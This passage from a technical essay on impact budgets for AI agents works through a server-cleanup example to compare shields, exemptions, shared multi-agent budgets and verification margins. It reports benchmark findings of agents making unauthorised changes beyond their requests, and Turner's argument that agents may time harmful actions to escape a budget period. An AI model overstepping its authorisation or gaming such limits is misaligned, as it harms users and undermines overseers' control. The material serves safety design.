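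The agent also has to update its budget as it goes. When outcomes are certain, it can subtract the side effects of each action, with an adjustment for discounting. This doesn't work when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a move causes 2 units of side effects, and finishing the task afterward is equally likely to require 2 or 14 more. The expected total is 2 + 8 = 10, which fits a budget of 10. Subtracting the first 2 units leaves 8. If the move goes badly, the remaining 14 units don't fit, so no action is allowed. If it goes well, the agent needs only 2 units but may use all 8. If the agent would use all 8 in the good case and finish with the minimum of 14 in the bad case, its expected total is 2 + (8 + 14) ÷ 2 = 13, which is over the original budget.

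Brahmanage and Kumar instead set the new budget to the lowest expected cost from the new state, plus any slack the agent had before it acted. The example has no slack, so the budget becomes 2 after the good outcome and 14 after the bad one, and the expected total stays at 10. They prove that an agent that takes only passing actions keeps its expected cost within the original budget, provided that budget is at least the lowest expected cost at the start, which is the lower end of the interval. The method may exclude some policies that would also meet the limit.

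This guarantee applies to the average over many runs. In the bad outcome, the agent still uses 16 units against a budget of 10. More uncertainty can also raise the smallest budget that any policy can meet. Brahmanage and Kumar tested a gridworld in which the agent moved in its intended direction only some of the time. When it did so too rarely, no policy could meet the budget.

The test also doesn't keep the task possible, because it uses the lowest future cost regardless of reward. On the server, waiting usually adds no cost, so a state passes even if the agent can no longer free any space within its budget. To protect the task, a designer has to find the lowest cost among only the ways of finishing it.

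### When every plan is bad

Sometimes no plan that does the task is acceptable. Suppose only one set of backups remains, so the careful plan is no longer available, and the company's limit is 10 units. The quick plan and the third plan both have an impact of 40. The situation is worse if the disk is also about to fill up, because waiting would then stop the accounts database and have an impact of 35 units, compared with the state of the server when the agent started.

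Researchers have proposed four ways to deal with a limit that blocks the task. The table shows what the agent does under each and how many units people actually lose.

| Rule | Careful plan unavailable | Disk also about to fill |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 10 only | Waits: 0 | No plan passes |
| Task score at most 0.3 below the best | Quick or third plan: 40 | Quick or third plan: 40 |
| At most 10 units above the safest plan | Waits: 0 | Quick plan: 40 |
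| Limit of 10, but deletions don't count | Quick plan: 40 | Quick plan: 40 |
| Stop and ask | Waits: 0 | 35 if nobody answers in time |

### Limiting the loss of performance

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a method that limits the loss in task performance instead of the side effects. The designer chooses how far the agent may fall short of its best possible task performance, and the agent minimises side effects within this slack. If all four server plans are available, the agent selects the careful plan with a slack of 0.3. With a slack of 0.2, the careful plan's score is too low, and the agent has to choose between two plans with an impact of 40.

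Without any slack, the agent considers side effects only to break ties in task score. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes this strict ordering, in which even the smallest gain on the first priority outweighs any gain on the second. An agent could then delete every backup to raise its task score from 0.999 to 1. Putting side effects first doesn't work on the server either, because the agent will always wait if waiting is harmless.

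The slack method never makes the task impossible, since the plan with the best score always qualifies. It can also handle unavoidable side effects, such as splashing pedestrians when every road to a car's destination has puddles. But it puts no upper limit on harm. If the least harmful plan within the slack had an impact of 400 units, the agent would still carry it out. Saisubramanian and colleagues accept this and consider the method unsuitable where side effects are critical to safety.

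### Limits relative to the safest action

Another approach measures each action against the safest one available. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use a shield, a program that checks the agent's actions and blocks the dangerous ones. They argue that an absolute threshold is unsuitable because in some states every action carries a large risk. Their shield allows an action if

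δ × risk of the action ≤ lowest risk of any available action,

where δ lies between 0 and 1. If δ is 1, only the safest actions pass, and if δ is 0, every action does. At least one action always passes, so the agent never gets stuck. In a Pac-Man game and a simulated warehouse, agents with the shield performed better than agents without it and violated safety less often.

The weakness is that the limit loosens as the situation gets worse. With δ at 0.5, an action may have twice the lowest available risk. If the safest action has a risk of 0.01, the shield allows up to 0.02, but if the safest action has a risk of 0.4, it allows up to 0.8. The rule is also too strict when waiting has no risk, because only actions with no risk pass and the server agent can't do its task. A fixed margin above the safest action avoids this second problem, but with a margin of 10 units, the limit rises from 10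 to 45 when the disk is about to fill, and the agent deletes the backups.

Two newer shields use a relative limit only as a fallback. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies an absolute threshold and, if no action meets it, allows only actions within a set distance of the safest one. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar fallback around the action closest to the threshold. These fallbacks are better than a purely relative limit because they don't loosen the rule while safe actions exist. They still let the agent choose among bad actions when there are no others, so the margin should be small or zero.

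Relative limits also fail to control the total risk. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) give an example with an overall limit of 0.1 on the probability of a bad outcome. The relative shield allows a risky action in each of two successive states, and an agent that takes both exceeds the limit.

They also prove that no shield can guarantee such a limit without interfering with any safe policy. Suppose an agent is equally likely to end up in either of two situations, each offering an action certain to cause harm, and the limit on the probability of harm is 0.5. A policy that takes the harmful action in only one of the situations meets the limit. But a shield has information only about the situation that occurs, not about what the agent would have done in the other. If it allows both harmful actions, an agent that takes whichever one is available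 causes harm every time. The shield therefore has to block at least one of them, which interferes with a policy that meets the limit.

### Exempting the intended effect

A limit may also block a task because the measure counts the desired result as a side effect. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, a penalty weight above 1 stopped the agent from reaching its goal. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed not counting the intended effect. They wanted an AI to be able to send people a useful message even though it had to have almost no impact compared with never being switched on. In their scheme, another device sends a random message if the AI stays off. The measure compares only worlds in which people receive the same message, so the message's content doesn't count as impact.

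In the earlier server example, news of the agent's activity added 100 units to every plan except waiting. Exempting the news can restore a useful interval for the limit, because the careful plan returns to 5 units and the quick plan to 40.

The limit doesn't protect against harm from the effects it exempts. Armstrong and Levinstein stress that the message itself can still be very dangerous, because their method only blocks the AI's other ways of influencing the world. If the company exempts "deleting files", none of the quick plan's impact is counted, whereas if it exempts only "more free space", the lost backups still count. A narrow exemption is safer, but to write one, the designer must know which parts of the result people want.

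Armstrong and Levinstein also considered exempting success instead of a particular message. Suppose an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and people later announce that it did better than all the others. The measure compares worlds in which people make this announcement, with and without the AI. A random choice would succeed one time in a thousand, so the AI only makes an outcome that could happen by chance much more likely. They wanted success without the AI to be reasonably probable, so that the world used for comparison would not itself be unusual. The method is therefore poorly suited to tasks that almost never succeed without the AI.

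One proposal for a task with a large intended effect, such as deflecting an asteroid with a laser, is to have one AI calculate the horizontal aim and another the vertical aim. Each AI must have a low impact only in worlds where the other is switched off, and in those worlds the laser misses. Together they can hit the asteroid. The scheme fails if the AIs can move around and discover that both are switched on, because each is designed to act as though the other were off.

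### Stopping to ask

The remaining option is to let the limit block the task and have the agent ask for help. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh for an agent that doesn't know which features of its surroundings people mind it changing. The agent first looks for a plan that leaves all the uncertain features alone. If it finds none, it asks a person which features it may change, choosing the questions that best reduce worst-case regret. In a later version, the agent also works out whether some side effects are unavoidable, and stops if they are.

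Of the four approaches, only this one stops the agent from going ahead with a bad plan on its own. But stopping can also be harmful. When the disk is about to fill, waiting for an answer may cause 35 units of harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that the method doesn't suit cases where people expect the agent to finish its task while reducing unavoidable side effects as far as possible.

The agent may also fail to ask when it should. Suppose the company marks the existence of each backup as a feature the agent may not change without permission. The quick and careful plans would then both need approval. The third plan deletes nothing, so the agent could carry it out without asking, even though it would make all four later tasks less likely to succeed. A list of protected features doesn't limit option loss, so an agent that follows one still needs a numerical limit.

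Permission can also be too broad. If the agent asks whether it may change the backups and someone says yes, that permission covers the quick plan as well as the careful one. An agent that has calculated the lower end of the interval can make a more specific request. With a limit of 4, it can report that the lowest-impact way to free space has an impact of 5 units and removes the oldest backups, and ask for an exception for that plan alone. Whoever has the authority to grant exceptions then knows what they are accepting. While it waits, the agent can take the available action that causes the least loss, which limits the damage if the answer is late.

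## Limits that depend on the request, the situation and what has been used up

A limit of 10 units per plan suits the server agent on an ordinary day, because it allows the careful plan, which has an impact of 5 units, and rules out the quick plan, which has an impact of 40. The same limit fails in other circumstances. If the user only asked which files take up the most space, the agent shouldn't delete anything. If the agent repeats the careful plan every week, each run stays within the limit while the backups gradually disappear. And if ten agents share the server, each can stay within 10 units while their combined impact reaches 100.

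A good measure of option loss adjusts to part of the situation. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which sorts agents' actions by how people could recover from them, gives the example of an edit to a private file. A saved copy may make the edit recoverable, but restoring it can erase what a colleague has written since. If the world model predicts this, the measured loss rises and the limit can stay the same. But the measure doesn't include what the user has allowed, how much of a budget the agent has already used, or what other systems are about to do, so a limit has to account for these separately.

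### Changes the user did not authorise

The strictest limit based on the request allows no changes beyond those the user authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* measured how often agents keep to it. Its benchmark, SABench, has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes the request authorises. A program reads the log of the agent's actions and flags every successful change that isn't on the list. The only automatic exception is for marking a message as read while handling it.

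In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's urgent complaint, and a ticket about the same problem is open in another tool. Only the reply is on the list. Four of the 11 models also added a comment to the ticket, which broke the limit even though the comment did no obvious damage.

Agents made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of all runs. The 12.8% given earlier for runs that met the user's goal includes runs on 45 tasks with ambiguous requests, such as a request to forward an email when two emails fit the description. The agent is supposed to ask which one, so no changes are authorised. These tasks have no goal to check, so every run on them counts as having met it. They account for 192 of the 252 runs that met the goal and broke the limit. On the 156 clear tasks, 4.1% of the runs that met the goal also made an unauthorised change, which is a better estimate of how often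 an agent does what it was asked and then something extra.

Ambiguity also explains most of the difference between kinds of workspace. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two columns and the number of tasks of each kind.

| What surrounds the target | All requests | Ambiguous requests | Clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing closely related | 9.4% | 10.6% | 9.1% |
| Recipients outside the company | 11.0% | 16.7% | 9.1% |
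| A series, thread or parent ticket | 22.1% | 76.1% | 8.5% |
| Related records in other tools | 21.0% | 62.2% | 6.9% |

Across all requests, agents broke the limit about twice as often when the target was tied to other records, but on clear requests there was no difference. Related records seem to lead to violations mainly when the agent doesn't know which one the user means and guesses. The evidence is thin, since only eight ambiguous tasks involved a series, thread or parent ticket.

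The rate also depends on what counts as authorised. Counting routine bookkeeping as authorised removes 12 of the 421 unauthorised changes and leaves the rate at 15.2%. If any extra change to an object the user had asked the agent to change counts as authorised, the rate falls to 13.3%. Counting only changes visible outside the workspace lowers it to 7.6%. That last definition would be a poor choice for the server, because nobody outside the company can see the agent delete a backup.

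People also don't always agree on which changes an agent may make. Three volunteers who did not know the benchmark's verdicts judged 106 possible changes and reached no clear majority on 28 of them. They agreed with the benchmark on 72 of the other 78, and would have allowed the remaining six, which the benchmark forbids. *OverAct* (2026) distinguishes between the scope that a user's words literally entail and the scope the user would want. It scores agents against the literal scope, but does not claim that users always object when an agent goes beyond it.

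*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models on 286 tasks based on real incidents. In 19.2% of 6,864 runs, the agent did something the request had not authorised. The tasks differ from SABench's, so this doesn't show that newer models are worse. The paper also compared pairs of tasks that differed in whether the unauthorised action did direct harm. The rates were 17.9% with harm and 20.8% without, a difference small enough to be chance, so the agents were not clearly more careful when the action did direct harm.

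A rule about authorisation flags the harmless comment on the ticket, but it would allow the quick plan if the request were to clear out the backup folder. The company therefore also needs a limit on option loss. Some overreach would still pass both rules. In an example from *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent drafting a follow-up email searches a manager's mailbox for useful details. The search changes nothing, so neither rule applies, and the company would also have to limit which data the agent may read.

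### Writing the limit into the request

Agents keep to a boundary much more reliably when the request states it. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder that contained the only copy of some passwords. When the prompt spelled out what the agent was allowed to touch, Anthropic's Claude Code never overstepped in the scenarios they compared. Without that statement, it overstepped in 17.1% of runs. Qu and colleagues regard this as a problem for testing, because an agent that follows a written boundary hasn't shown that it can infer an unwritten one. For a company that only wants its agent to stay within the boundary, stating it in the prompt is an easy remedy.

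The request can also contain numbers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, requires the assistant and the user to agree on how far the assistant may act on its own. The agreement covers acceptable side effects and can include a maximum cost, a deadline and the permitted tools. In one example, an assistant asked to book a business trip proposes a total of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours before it books anything. If it later needs more money or time, it has to ask, even if exceeding the agreement seems to be in the user's interest. Under such a scheme, *R* is set for each job instead of for the system. The company using the server agent could ask it to free 200 gigabytes by Friday while lowering the chance of restoring a lost record by no more than 0.1.

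Asking first can leave more tasks unfinished. *Task Success Is Not Enough* instructed three models to stop and ask before making a change that outsiders could see or that affected something the user had not named. On 115 tasks, the share of runs with unauthorised changes fell by 52% to 71%, but the share that met the goal fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. The benchmark does not simulate a full conversation, so some of those unfinished tasks might have gone ahead if the user had answered.

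In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a simulated user answered the agents' questions. Agents that asked before finishing broke the rules in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The agents that asked may also have been more careful in other ways, so asking may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI warns that if an assistant asks about every trivial action, users get into the habit of approving everything.

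### Dividing what is left by the steps that remain

When a request comes with a total for the whole job, the agent still has to decide how much of it a single action may use. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, recalculates this before every action:

limit on the next action = (remaining budget ÷ remaining steps) × *g*.

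The remaining budget is the original total minus the cost of the agent's actions so far. The factor *g* is at most 1 and shrinks as the situation becomes riskier. In Tomashevskiy's driving simulations, it depended on traffic density and how quickly that density was changing. If the estimated cost of the agent's next action exceeds the limit, a shield substitutes a safer action.

The table applies this rule to the server, with a budget of 20 units for ten weekly clean-ups and *g* equal to 1. The careful plan uses 5 units per clean-up.

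| Week | Remaining budget | Weeks left | Limit | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 2 | Waits |
| 4 | 20 | 7 | 2.9 | Waits |
| 7 | 20 | 4 | 5 | Careful plan |
| 8 | 15 | 3 | 5 | Careful plan |
| 9 | 10 | 2 | 5 | Careful plan |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 5 | Careful plan |

With *n* steps left, an action may use at most 1/*n* of what remains of the 20-unit budget, so the total never exceeds the budget. This assumes that the estimates of each action's side effects are right and that some action always fits within the limit, which a designer would have to check in advance.

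Tomashevskiy's proof also requires the limits to sum to no more than the budget. This example doesn't meet that condition, because the limits add up to about 59 units if the agent waits all ten weeks. But the condition isn't necessary, since only what the agent uses counts against the budget.

A lower *g* postpones side effects more than it prevents them. Suppose the company sets *g* to 0.5 in week 8, while staff are closing the month's accounts. The limit falls to 2.5 and the agent waits. The 15 units stay in the budget, so the limit for week 9 is 7.5 instead of 5.

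Dividing the budget equally works well for jobs made up of many small, similar actions, such as steering a car, but less well for jobs that depend on a few large ones. The server agent does nothing for six weeks, and the disk might fill up while it waits, even though the budget would have covered four clean-ups from the start. If the agent has used nothing by week 10, however, the limit is 20 units, which is enough for the plan that deletes half the backups. An agent could even save up its budget to carry out that plan. A fixed ceiling of 6 units on any single action, applied alongside the changing limit, would prevent this and still allow the careful plan.

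In tests on four driving simulators, the shield reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%, with a reduction of between 84% and 96% in each simulator. The tests compared the shielded agent only with the same agent without a shield, so they show that blocking risky actions prevents collisions, but not that a changing limit works better than a fixed one, which was Tomashevskiy's main argument for the method. The detailed results also give almost the same standard deviations for collision rates as for distances between vehicles. The two measures are on very different scales, so the reported uncertainties may be wrong.

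### When the period ends

Turner's 2018 impact budget also carries penalties forward from one plan to the next. He explains why with a button that has a small impact each time the agent presses it and only sometimes helps with the agent's task. If penalties didn't carry over, the agent would never plan to press the button more than five times, but after each press that didn't help, it would make a new plan and press again, indefinitely.

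With the record, the agent subtracts the scaled penalties of all past actions from the value of every plan except doing nothing. If the budget is *N* = 25 and each week's clean-up is a new plan with a task score of 0.7, each run of the careful plan adds a penalty of 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2. The first run is worth 0.5, the second 0.3 and the third 0.1. A fourth would be worth −0.1, so the agent stops after three runs, having used 15 units. Without the record, every run would be worth 0.5 and the agent would never stop.

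Turner divides time into periods much longer than the agent needs for its plans, such as 100 years, and clears the record at the start of each one. The effect of clearing it is easier to see with shorter periods. If the budget were 20 units every ten weeks, the agent could use 20 units in week 10 and another 20 in week 11. It would stay within both budgets but use 40 units in two weeks, as much as the quick plan.

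Turner identified further problems near the end of a period. The penalty captures less of an action's long-term impact as the end approaches, so the agent may have a reason to delay harmful actions until then. It might also arrange for their effects to arrive after the period ends. He suggested that people could discourage delay by committing to shut down any agent that does nothing for a long time and then resumes work. He did not think an endless period would solve the problem, because he expected the measured long-term impact of making a paperclip to shrink towards zero, which would leave the budget without a unit.

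A rolling total avoids the double spending. If the limit applies to any ten consecutive weeks, an agent that uses 20 units in week 10 can't use more until week 20. But the agent can then delete more backups, even if nobody has recovered the ones it deleted in week 10. Removing a loss from the total after ten weeks makes sense if the loss wears off, as with a few days of slow access to moved files. A permanent loss should keep counting until someone restores what the agent destroyed. Unless losses are restored, the budget for them only shrinks, and someone eventually has to decide whether to grant a new one.

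Two proposals bring in a person at that point. OpenAI requires every agreement about an assistant's autonomy to include a shutdown timer. When it runs out, the assistant stops until someone confirms a new agreement. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a governance framework for military AI agents, scores each action from 0 for fully reversible to 1 for fully irreversible. The agent keeps a running total, and when it reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent must pause and request authorisation. Either rule is safer than automatic renewal, because the agent gains nothing by waiting for a renewal date. But the military score ignores how much is lost, as did early measures that counted one broken vase as much as a hundred. Permanently deleting one temporary file would score 1, the same as permanently deleting every backup.

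### One budget for many agents

Even if each agent stays within its own limit, their combined side effects can exceed it. OpenAI requires any sub-agents to work under the same agreement as the assistant that delegates to them. If ten sub-agents each had their own $4,000 limit, they could spend $40,000 together. To keep the total within $4,000, they would have to share one account.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated this problem in *The Irreversibility Budget* with 50 agents that buy supplies for a company. Each agent may spend up to $50,000 per purchase, and there is a limit on how often it can buy. The company tolerates $250,000 of unrecoverable loss per trading day. When the company has to back out of a purchase, it recovers three-quarters of the money on average. On an ordinary day the agents buy independently, but an alert about rising prices briefly makes each agent 100 times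 more likely to propose a purchase.

With individual limits only, every purchase passed its checks, but the total loss exceeded the company's $250,000 tolerance in all 300 runs. The loss averaged about $600,000, or 2.4 times the tolerance. It grew with the number of agents, staying within the tolerance with ten agents but reaching 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 and 48 times, or about $12 million, with 1,000. Part of this growth follows from the setup, since the tolerance stayed fixed while the number of agents increased.

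The alternative is a budget that all the agents share. Before each purchase, a program that the agents can't alter reserves part of the budget for a possible loss, and it blocks the purchase if too little is left. The reserved amount, or charge, is 52% of the purchase price, because the unrecoverable part is no larger than that in 95% of cases. No run exceeded the tolerance, and the average loss stayed near 0.48 times the tolerance regardless of the number of agents. This is because, with a 52% charge, purchases worth about $481,000 use up the whole budget, and the company loses a quarter of their value on average, or $120,000.

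Splitting the budget into fixed shares would also control the total, but it would make most purchases impossible, even on days when most of the agents bought nothing. Each of the 50 agents would get $5,000, and the charge for a typical $15,000 purchase is $7,800. A shared budget lets a busy agent use what the others don't need.

The program has to reserve the amount before the purchase goes through. Mohammadi also tried stopping all the agents once their observed losses reached the tolerance. When losses were reported immediately, the total loss ended at 1.03 times the tolerance. When reports arrived 50 time steps late, the total reached 2.2 times the tolerance, which is hardly better than with individual limits.

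### How large the shared budget should be

Mohammadi also varied the size of the shared budget.

| Budget | Purchases that went through | Runs that exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| $125,000 | 93% of routine purchases | None expected |
| $250,000 | All routine purchases before the alert, 14% of those during it | None of 300 |
| $500,000 | More of those during the alert | Up to 33% |

A budget equal to the tolerance therefore interferes little with ordinary work until an alert comes. After that, the budget is empty and even routine purchases must wait for the next period. Letting a person approve up to 50 extra purchases restored activity after the alert to 93% of what the agents proposed and added $75,000 of exposure. The company can see and account for that amount because the program records it as an exception and does not raise the budget.

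The basic rule also doesn't account for how useful each purchase is. It approves purchases in the order they arrive until the budget runs out, so a minor early purchase can leave too little of the budget for an important later one.

### When the charge is wrong

The shared budget limits the sum of the charges, which protects the company only if the charges reflect what it can lose. When Mohammadi cut every charge to half its correct value, the total loss exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. Doubling the budget has almost the same effect, because both changes let twice as many purchases through. When the charges were four times too high, the agents carried out only 5%, by value, of the purchases they proposed. The company soon notices an excessive charge because work stops, but it may not notice one that is too low until it has lost the money. Mohammadi concludes that it is better to set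 a doubtful charge too high than too low.

A more serious problem arises when the same event affects all the purchases. In another test, the alert also lowered, from 75% to 25%, the average share of the price that the company could recover. The charges were still based on normal conditions, and the total loss exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs. If recovery were that poor for every purchase in a full budget, the company would lose about $361,000 instead of $120,000. Raising the charges during the alert helped only if it happened almost at once. With a delay of five time steps, the loss still exceeded the tolerance in 39% of runs, and with a delay of ten, raising the charges did not help.

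Shared causes are likely to be common. In public records of agents attempting the same customer-service tasks several times, the task largely determined which actions with outside effects the agents took. Agents that face the same situation tend to do the same thing, so their losses tend to occur together.

A charge set at the 95th percentile can also leave out rare, large losses. If an action has a 4% chance of losing $1 million and otherwise loses nothing, its charge is zero because it loses nothing in 96% of cases. Fifty such independent actions would all pass, although the chance of at least one loss would be 87%. Mohammadi mentions expected shortfall as an alternative, which is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. By that measure, each action would carry a charge of $800,000, and even one would exceed the budget.

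### Money and option loss as shared units

Money is a good unit for a shared budget because many companies already state their tolerance for loss in it, and because separate losses can be added together. But Mohammadi doubts that exposed data, interrupted services and damaged reputations can be measured on the same scale as financial losses, and suggests separate budgets where they can't. The dollar value of a loss also depends on who bears it. A company might value a lost customer record at the $20 it would pay in compensation, while the customer may need that record to claim a pension. A budget based on the company's figure could allow the agents to delete thousands of records.

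Measuring option loss avoids assigning a value to the record, but option losses can't simply be added across agents. Suppose a record has two copies, and two agents each plan to delete a different one. Each agent assumes the other copy will remain, so each calculates a loss of zero. A shared budget that adds the two figures shows no loss, even though both copies will be gone. Adding can also overstate the loss, because if two agents plan to delete the same file, the budget counts its loss twice.

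To avoid both errors, the program that manages the budget can calculate each new loss as if the actions it has already approved had taken place. It then counts no loss for the first deletion and the full loss of the record for the second, which it can block. This requires a world model that covers every agent with access to the server, including other companies' agents.

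## Allowing for error in the measurement

Even a world model that covers every agent on the server will be slightly wrong, and so will the option loss that a verifier calculates from it. A plan that appears to meet a limit of 0.05 may exceed it. To rule this out, the verifier has to reject plans whose calculated loss is too close to the limit. If the model is poor enough, the verifier has to reject every plan except waiting.

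### How small errors add up

Total variation measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are by taking the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. If copying a file fails once in 1,000 attempts and the probability of failure in the model is zero, the model's error for that step is 0.001. Let *e* be the largest such error for any action in any situation, and let *H* be the number of steps from the start of the plan to the deadline for the later task.

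The probability of any event within *H* steps is then wrong by at most 1 − (1 − *e*)ᴴ, which is never more than *He*, as Bian and Abate proved in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (2017). Lobel and Parr give a short argument of the same kind in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024). The real probabilities and the model's overlap by at least 1 − *e* at the first step. Each further step keeps at least a fraction 1 − *e* of that overlap, so the overlap after *H* steps is at least (1 − *e*)ᴴ and the error is at most 1 − (1 − *e*)ᴴ.

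Option loss is the difference between two such probabilities, one for waiting and one for the plan. Each can be wrong by *He*, and the errors can go in opposite directions, so the loss can be wrong by 2*He*. The verifier can therefore be certain that a plan meets the limit *R* only if

measured loss + 2*He* ≤ *R*.

Suppose the server agent deletes only exact duplicates and the model shows no loss on any task. The limit on the loss for restoring a record is 0.05, and *H* is 200. The margin is 400*e*, so even this harmless plan passes only if *e* is at most 0.05 ÷ 400 = 0.000125, or one error in 8,000 steps. Using the exact formula instead of *He* raises that figure only to about 0.000127.

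Better mathematics can't shrink the margin much, because a model's error can hide a loss almost that large. Suppose that in the model, every step has a 0.000125 chance of making the last backup unreadable, whatever the agent does. In reality, the chance is zero if the agent waits and 0.00025 if it carries out the plan. The model shows no loss from the plan, and its error at each step is only 0.000125, but the true loss after 200 steps is about 0.049. Lobel and Parr use a similar example with two states to prove that their own bound is tight. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from their result that improvements have to come from how people train models.

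### Limits too tight to verify

The smallest limit that a verifier could ever confirm is 2*He*.

| Error per step | 10 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.4 | none |
| 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0002 | 0.004 | 0.02 |

Below these figures, the only plan that passes is waiting, which has a loss of zero because the verifier compares waiting with itself. A company that sets a limit of 0.01 with an error of 0.0001 and 200 steps has stopped its agent from working, perhaps without realising it. The company can improve the model, choose an earlier deadline or loosen the limit. If it loosens the limit, it should say so, because ignoring the margin also loosens it, but without anyone having agreed to the change.

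The mean loss and the largest loss over several tasks need the same margin as the loss on a single task. With a limit of 0.1 on the mean, the careful plan's loss of 0.025 leaves room for an error of 0.075, so *e* can be as large as 0.00019 over 200 steps. The total loss over four tasks needs a margin four times as large.

Measurement error matters most when the reference action is small. Compressing one folder lowered the chance of each later task by 0.005, and over 200 steps an error of only 0.0000125 per step could hide that effect or double it. A designer who scales impact this way should measure the reference action directly rather than rely on a long simulation.

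The learned world models that researchers have tested fall well short of this accuracy. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to predict what a text-based environment would return after each action. In a simulated household, the best model predicted 99.87% of steps exactly, but its error of 0.0013 is still about ten times too large for the example with the duplicates. Accuracy was 79% for a simulated shopping site and 49% for calls to software tools, which are more like the work on the server. Some of these mismatches may be harmless differences in wording.

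These figures are averages, but *e* has to cover every step. An average would be enough if it came from the steps involved in the plan and the later tasks, but accuracy can drop when an agent starts to behave differently. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), the accuracy of a fixed world model fell from 81% to 68% as the agent trained in ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory. A model that continued to learn stayed at 84–86%, but it predicted only about three-quarters of the steps that ended an episode. Deleting the last backup is a similar step, because it happens rarely and determines what is possible afterwards.

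Errors do not always add up to as much as the formula allows. Li, Wang and colleagues also let seven agents act entirely inside a world model and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. In the household, the average success rate was 58% in the model and 59% in the replay. The worst case was in a set of text adventures, where one agent succeeded every time in the model but only 69% of the time in the replay, an error of 31 percentage points that would make a limit of 0.05 meaningless.

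Replacing the worst-case margin with a typical error would be risky, because the agent chooses its plan after looking at the model. An agent that searches for the highest-scoring plan within the limit tends to find plans whose loss the model underestimates. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes how planners exploit model errors in this way, and reports that existing remedies reduce accumulating errors but do not eliminate them. The margin of 2*He* holds for every plan at once, so it still works however long the agent searches.

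### Estimating the error from data

In practice nobody knows *e*, so the company has to estimate it from tests. Suppose the model assumes that copying a file never fails. To show with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is at most 0.000125, the company needs about 24,000 test copies without a single failure. The verifier's result then holds with 95% confidence rather than certainty, because there is a small chance that a higher failure rate would produce no failures in the tests.

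*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the standard way to allow for measurement error across a whole model. The designer uses the data to calculate a range for each transition probability, choosing the ranges so that they all contain the true values with a set overall confidence (99.9% in the paper's experiments). The verifier then assumes the worst values within those ranges. With thousands of transitions, each range has to be very wide or based on a great deal of data.

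Their own method needs less data because it uses what the transitions have in common. In one example, a controller sends commands to a Mars rover over two unreliable satellite channels. The chance that a command arrives depends on the rover's position, but each channel is equally reliable everywhere, so data from one position narrows the range of possible values at the others. On the server, if a thousand kinds of file all fail to copy at the same unknown rate, 24 tests of each kind provide the 24,000 tests needed. If the rates actually differ, the method may reveal the difference, because no single set of values will fit all the data.

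*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) uses similar ranges for the failure rates of an agent's tools to bound the probability that the agent breaks a rule. It assumes that attackers cannot affect how often the tools fail, but a failure rate measured in ordinary use may be far too low when someone is looking for inputs that make the tool fail.

A company can sometimes avoid the long chain of steps by testing the later task itself. Suppose staff carry out the plan on a copy of the server and then restore a record in 59 out of 59 independent attempts. They can be 95% confident that the chance of success is at least 0.95, and therefore that the plan lowered it by at most 0.05, whatever it was before. This shortcut only suits tasks that almost always succeed, and the copy has to behave like the real server.

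### Expected loss, percentiles and probabilities

A perfect model would still leave the outcome of a plan uncertain. Suppose the agent moves all the backups to a new disk. There is a 92% chance that the move works and the chance of restoring a record stays at 0.5, and an 8% chance that the move destroys the backups and the chance of restoring a record falls to 0. Averaged over both outcomes, the chance of restoring a record is 0.92 × 0.5 = 0.46, so the expected loss is 0.04, although the actual loss will be either 0 or 0.5.

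The drops in probability in the server table are averages of this kind, so limiting them limits expected loss. A designer can instead limit a high percentile of the loss, such as the 95th, which the loss stays within in 95% of cases, or limit the probability that the loss exceeds a set amount. The table compares the move against three limits: an expected loss of at most 0.05, a 95th percentile of at most 0.05, and a chance of at most 1% of losing more than 0.1.

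| Chance that the move fails | Expected loss | 95th percentile | Chance of losing more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.04, passes | 0.5, fails | 8%, fails |
| 4% | 0.02, passes | 0, passes | 4%, fails |
| 0.5% | 0.0025, passes | 0, passes | 0.5%, passes |

The percentile limit and the probability limit are two ways of writing the same kind of rule. A 95th percentile of at most 0.05 means a chance of at most 5% that the loss exceeds 0.05. The probability version is clearer because whoever sets the limit must choose both the size of a serious loss and how often it may happen. Neither version limits how far the loss can exceed the set amount, which was also the weakness of the 95th-percentile charges for the purchasing agents.

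It is reasonable to limit expected loss when losses are small and frequent enough to average out. For its only set of backups, the company should instead limit the probability of losing them. That limit needs its own margin, because if the move takes 100 steps, the measured probability of failure can be wrong by 100*e*. The company can therefore verify a 1% limit only if *e* is at most 0.0001, even when the measured probability is zero.

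### Limits on the cost that actually occurs

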